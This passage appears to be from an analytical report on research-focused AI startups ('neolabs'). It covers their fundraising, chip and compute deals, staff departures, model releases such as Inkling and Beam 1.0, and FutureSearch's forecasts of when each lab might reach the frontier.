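Partners are also harder to find. Radical Ventures notes that the big cloud companies have mostly partnered with AI developers already, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. It now considers the need for guaranteed multi-year access to chips a tighter constraint than money. Nvidia has become the most active corporate investor in these labs, and its deal with SSI shows that a chipmaker can take the role a cloud company once had.

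A neolab could still follow Anthropic's route, but Radical Ventures expects that to take tens of billions of dollars. A breakthrough might persuade investors to provide the money, but the lab would have to disclose enough to convince them. The more people know that the method works, the sooner competitors will look for it.

### Hiring and buying the inventors

An incumbent that can't reconstruct a method can try to hire the people who found it. Radical Ventures says researchers at struggling labs may leave for incumbents that offer ten times their pay. A few departures may be enough to transfer the main idea and can also slow the lab that loses them.

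Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Sutskever said nobody else from SSI went with Gross, so a well-funded lab can keep nearly all of its staff if they believe in its plan.

Sometimes a company hires a lab's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the lab. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024. That August, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought its founders back to Google. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had co-written the transformer paper while working there.

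An incumbent can reasonably pay such prices. If OpenAI spends $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026, a method that did the same work with half the compute would be worth up to $12.5 billion a year, twice the valuation of Flapping Airplanes. Radical Ventures treats such a sale as the middle outcome for neolabs, between reaching the frontier and closing down. It warns that there are few suitable buyers, that regulators are paying more attention to these deals, and that some deals leave investors with little.

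## What the research-focused labs have raised, built and shipped

Research-focused labs have raised a great deal of money, and two have released large models that outsiders can test. But as of December 2026, none of these labs has publicly shown a learning method that incumbents would need to copy or buy.

Estimates of how much neolabs have raised depend on which companies are counted. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. Of The Economist's 29 labs, fewer than 35% (at most ten) had a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

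The table covers nine of them. A dash means that there is no confirmed figure or result.

| Lab | Founders | Research bet | Money raised | Compute secured | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross | New method, kept secret | About $8 billion | Ten times its mid-2026 compute within a year, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems | None |
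| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | New method: learning from far less data | $1.18 billion | – | Claims about chip software |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | New method: learning from experience without human data | $1.1 billion | A large Nvidia cluster on Google Cloud | – |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | New method: abstract world models | $1.03 billion | – | – |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek | New method: 100 times less data | – | – | – |
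| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker and a co-founder | New method: models that keep learning from use | $50 million | – | – |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and a co-founder | Known methods, with parameters that anyone can download | About $4.6 billion | Rented chips at $150 million a month | Beam 1.0, a language model |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati and others | Mostly known methods, with models that customers can adapt | More than $2 billion | At least one gigawatt from early 2027 | Inkling, a language model, and Tinker, a tool for adapting models |
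| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals | Automated research | $1.2 billion | Google as cloud partner | Claims about 5,000 automated improvement loops |

Excluding Core Automation, the research-focused labs have raised about $19 billion, less than two fifths of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute for 2026 alone. The labs seeking a new method raised about $11 billion of the total, and SSI raised 70% of that $11 billion.

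Reflection and Thinking Machines differ from incumbents mainly in what they offer customers, so they could succeed as businesses without discovering anything about learning. Discovery Loop wants AI to propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, starting with machine learning research. Recursive Superintelligence, which has a similar aim, had raised $650 million by May 2026 with fewer than 30 employees and no product (The Next Web, 2026). Automated research might find a more data-efficient way of learning, but investors in these two labs aren't mainly paying for that.

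### How well the figures hold up

Nvidia's investment in SSI is the largest and the hardest to confirm. SSI and Nvidia (2026) announced their partnership on 27 July and called the investment "substantial" without giving an amount. Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, reports $5 billion, citing one person briefed on the deal, and notes that Bloomberg reported the amount first. Adding about $3 billion from earlier rounds gives a total of $8 billion, the figure in both The Economist and FutureSearch. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

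Flapping Airplanes announced its $1 billion round itself, and Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* dates it to 21 October. The $6 billion valuation comes from press reports. Nine months earlier, the lab had raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

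Discovery Loop announced on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* lists Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as another investor. The company did not disclose its valuation, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

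Thinking Machines said in July 2025 that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025). Its total is now higher because Nvidia has since made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size. The totals for Reflection and AMI Labs come from FutureSearch. The Information reported in January 2026 that Core Automation was trying to raise $500 million to $1 billion.

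Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set up Ineffable Intelligence, and Silver became a director only in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind, according to British company records cited by Fortune (2026). Rose stepped down as a director in July. A spokesperson described him as a friend who helped Silver get the company running and said Silver does not consider him a co-founder.

#### Compute on very different terms

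Depending on the terms, a promise of chips can be worth more to a lab than cash. Thinking Machines has the largest such commitment, at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Developers often measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it draws. FutureSearch estimates that OpenAI's Stargate project, a group of data centres still under construction, is on course to reach about ten gigawatts.

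Reflection rents its chips at Colossus 2, a data centre owned by SpaceX, for $150 million a month. Everything the lab has raised would pay for about two and a half years of rent, with nothing left for salaries. Rallies' *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System* says the agreement runs from July 2026 through 2029, which would cost $6.3 billion in total. FutureSearch adds that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The lab can get out if it runs short of money, but it can't count on having the chips for a long project.

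### Inkling and Beam 1.0

Outsiders can compare Inkling and Beam with incumbents' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. FutureSearch reports that Inkling (975 billion parameters) scored 41 at release, ranking thirteenth of roughly 100 models, and that Beam 1.0, released on 16 October 2026, scored 30 at a time when a model needed 54 to rank fifth.

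Inkling's higher score doesn't show that it is the better model, because the two scores may come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve, and a model's score can fall sharply when it does. Inkling scored about 25 on a later version. If Beam's 30 comes from that version, Beam is about five points ahead of Inkling rather than 11 behind. Artificial Analysis changed the scale again in October with version 5, which thezvi thought made "a lot more sense" in *AI #192*. Rank is easier to compare across versions than score, and neither model has come close to the top five.

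Both results mainly test how well a new team can carry out methods that others already know. Inkling is a mixture of experts, a common design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Beam's distinguishing feature is that anyone can download its parameters, which affects who can use the model but not how it learns. The two models' low scores therefore don't show whether a new learning method would work, and first-place rankings wouldn't have shown it either.

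These results do provide some evidence about reaching the frontier by known methods. Former OpenAI employees made up nearly two thirds of the Thinking Machines team in July 2025, so many of its staff had seen a leading developer at work. That experience and $2 billion were not enough to produce a top-five model. This fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier.

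Inkling and Beam may be poor guides to what these labs can do later. Thinking Machines was still waiting for its gigawatt of chips when it released Inkling, and Reflection had been paying full rent at Colossus 2 for less than four months when it released Beam. But Reflection is well behind Anthropic's pace. Anthropic led Epoch AI's index about three years after its founding, and Reflection was already more than two and a half years old when Beam came out.

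In October, thezvi's *AI #190* listed "Nvidia to buy Reflection" among the week's financial news, but this still needs confirmation from one of the companies. If the report is true, Reflection would be an example of a sale, which Radical Ventures treats as the middle outcome for neolabs.

### What the other labs have shown

#### Safe Superintelligence

SSI has released nothing, but *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company wrote in July, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." SSI is claiming that it has found an idea and now wants to validate it with larger runs. According to the announcement, Nvidia invested after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research. So at least one technically capable outsider examined the work and chose to invest, although Nvidia also stood to gain a large customer for its chips.

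A month later, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the lab would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes. The newspaper also repeated claims that the model updates its parameters while it reads a document. This would be a form of test-time training, which other researchers have tried with much smaller models. One Toronto researcher claimed to have used an unnamed company's model with knowledge of everything he had written in the past 15 years.

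None of this is good evidence. Baker has a financial interest in SSI, the researcher did not name the company, and a model could recall 15 years of someone's writing by searching it rather than learning from it. The predicted week passed without a public launch, and Singh did not mention a model when she described SSI in late October. Globes reports that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, which would make it harder for him to stay out of the market as planned.

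#### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes' main technical claim is that it has built a "megakernel", a single program that the founders say can train a model, run a model and play video games on one graphics chip at the same time. A chip often sits idle while it waits for data from memory. The megakernel is supposed to fill that time with calculations for another task.

The lab's main goal is to reduce the amount of data a model needs. Asher Spector told TechCrunch that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to put to use in the economy, which is an argument for why the goal matters. The megakernel is not evidence of progress toward that goal, because better chip software doesn't reduce a model's data requirements.

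#### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how long a loop takes, how often it succeeds and how large the improvements are, since a few new training methods would be much more impressive than thousands of small speedups.

Dean also claims that each of the company's 43 staff is "at least 10 times" as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae notes that he cites "various metrics" but gives no details. The team has built its own system for tracking changes to code, a distributed file system and a scheduler for its servers, which suggests that it works fast. It has shared early results with a few companies but has announced no product or release date.

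Incumbents can lose prominent staff to new labs. Four of Google's best-known engineers and researchers left together in August to start Discovery Loop. On the same day, Alphabet reorganised its AI division, and Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role. But Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, so it may profit if the lab succeeds.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch has forecast when six of these labs will first have a frontier model, meaning one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index. An unreleased model counts if credible reporting and independent experts establish that it is at that level. The intervals in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. An upper end of "never" means FutureSearch sees at least a 10% chance that the lab never has a frontier model.

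| Lab | Median date | Interval | Median compute at the end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Median capital raised by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 | $12.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 | $7.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 | $8.8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 | $4.5 billion |
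| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 | $6.5 billion |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 | $2.6 billion |

These intervals are very wide. SSI's covers almost 12 years, so the nine-month difference between SSI and Thinking Machines means little. FutureSearch made the forecasts for Discovery Loop before the lab closed its first funding round.

Labs with higher compute forecasts don't always have earlier median dates. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have about three times as much compute as SSI in 2028 but gives it a later date. Reflection has a lower compute forecast than Ineffable but a date five years earlier, partly because it builds models that leaderboards can rank. FutureSearch says Ineffable's late date measures how long a lab that rejects language models will take to produce something leaderboards can rank.

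#### The conclusion FutureSearch draws

FutureSearch calls the labs' chances of being competitive for AGI "obviously low" and expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first. This view depends on its forecast of how fast the incumbents will progress, which puts superhuman capabilities around 2031. The company publicly committed itself to short timelines through its work on *AI 2027*, so its reputation partly depends on those timelines proving right. It also cites its forecasting record, saying it predicted in January that Anthropic would become the top lab of 2026.

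If superhuman AI arrived in 2036 instead, SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines would, by the same medians, have four or five years at the frontier first. Someone can therefore accept FutureSearch's dates for the neolabs and still reject its conclusion.

Its forecasts are also more favourable to the neolabs as a group than its conclusion suggests. A median of April 2031 means SSI has a 50% chance of having a frontier model by then, so the chance that at least one of the six has one must be 50% or higher. SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each have a chance of about 10% or more of having one by July 2028. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds by then would be at least 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The true figure is probably lower, because some obstacles, such as a chip shortage or very fast progress by incumbents, would hold back all three.

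Even so, fifth place is far from the lead. FutureSearch's definition covers labs that reach the frontier, but not those that only force incumbents to adopt a method.

#### What a leaderboard can miss

Public leaderboards can't rank a model that nobody outside the lab can use, so for SSI, FutureSearch expects to rely on leaks and expert opinion, as it says happened with Anthropic's Mythos before its release. This evidence may arrive late and will probably describe what the model can do rather than how it learned.

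Text-based tests also miss much of what AMI Labs is attempting. Palazzolo and Hornstein report in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* that some researchers consider what world models learn about physical interaction key to making robots work. A model that lets a robot handle unfamiliar objects after an hour of practice could be a major advance even if it scored zero on a law or programming test.

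Data-efficient language models have a similar problem. Suppose a lab's model learns as much from 100 billion tokens as an ordinary model learns from 10 trillion. That would be the 100-fold saving Core Automation is looking for. But an incumbent's model trained on 30 trillion tokens would probably still score higher on a general index, because it would know more. To see the gain, outsiders would have to compare the two methods on the same text, which an index of finished models doesn't do.

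### What a valuation shows

A valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares. Investors paid $1 billion for a sixth of Flapping Airplanes, if its $6 billion valuation includes the new money, and nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price.

Investors can rationally buy into a lab at a high valuation even if they expect it to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Flapping Airplanes will be worth $600 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors who bought at a valuation of $6 billion would break even on average if the chance of success were 1%. If the lab later sold enough new shares to halve their stake, they would need a 2% chance to break even and a 6% chance to triple their money on average.

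The lab could also be worth $6 billion without beating OpenAI. It might sell chip software, license a method that is useful only for specialised records, or sell itself. Its staff alone may be worth a lot to a buyer. Low (2026) mentions offers of more than $300 million for individual AI experts, and 20 people at that price would cost as much as the whole lab. Very few researchers get such offers, but the offers help explain why investors expect to recover something if the research fails.

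#### What investors say they are buying

Investors' explanations for backing these labs are as much about people as methods. Cahn's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Sequoia's announcement, calls data efficiency the bottleneck to the next level of AI, but it begins with founders so good that one wants to back them "no matter what they are working on". GV's *Better Wings* argues that intelligence requires new approaches as well as larger clusters, then describes Ben Spector's talent for attracting people. Spector founded Prod, an incubator behind companies valued at more than $50 billion combined, including the coding company Cursor. This is good evidence that he can spot and help capable founders, but much weaker evidence that his lab will find a better learning algorithm.

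Famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, also invested in Discovery Loop. LeCun's own lab rejects language models as a route to human-level AI, while FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to rely on them. LeCun may have invested to diversify or because he trusts Dean, so his investment is weak evidence of which method he thinks will win.

Nvidia has different reasons for investing. It has backed SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Ineffable and Recursive Superintelligence, and reportedly Flapping Airplanes, all of which need chips. Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's money by buying Nvidia processors, so Nvidia could do reasonably well from the deal even if SSI's research failed. Nvidia also benefits when more developers compete for its products, so it has a reason to support labs that a purely financial investor might turn down.

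#### The doubts

Ashu Garg, the investor who said that being incrementally better doesn't matter, expects "the vast majority" of neolabs to be only incrementally better, according to Low. That could include labs that do good research, since a lab could learn to train on a third as much data and still have nothing that would make customers leave an incumbent.

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) compares the new labs with Anthropic, which was also founded by former OpenAI employees. By November 2025, Anthropic expected to end the year with annualized revenue of $9 billion and had just announced another $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. A new lab that succeeds will have to compete with a company that already has customers and money, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic started when no company had much of a business in language models.

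Money has also not kept founding teams together. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and two other founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. Around the same time, Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Low says the departures rattled investors. When much of a lab's valuation depends on a few researchers, losing three founders can remove part of what investors paid for and give a competitor some of the lab's unpublished results.
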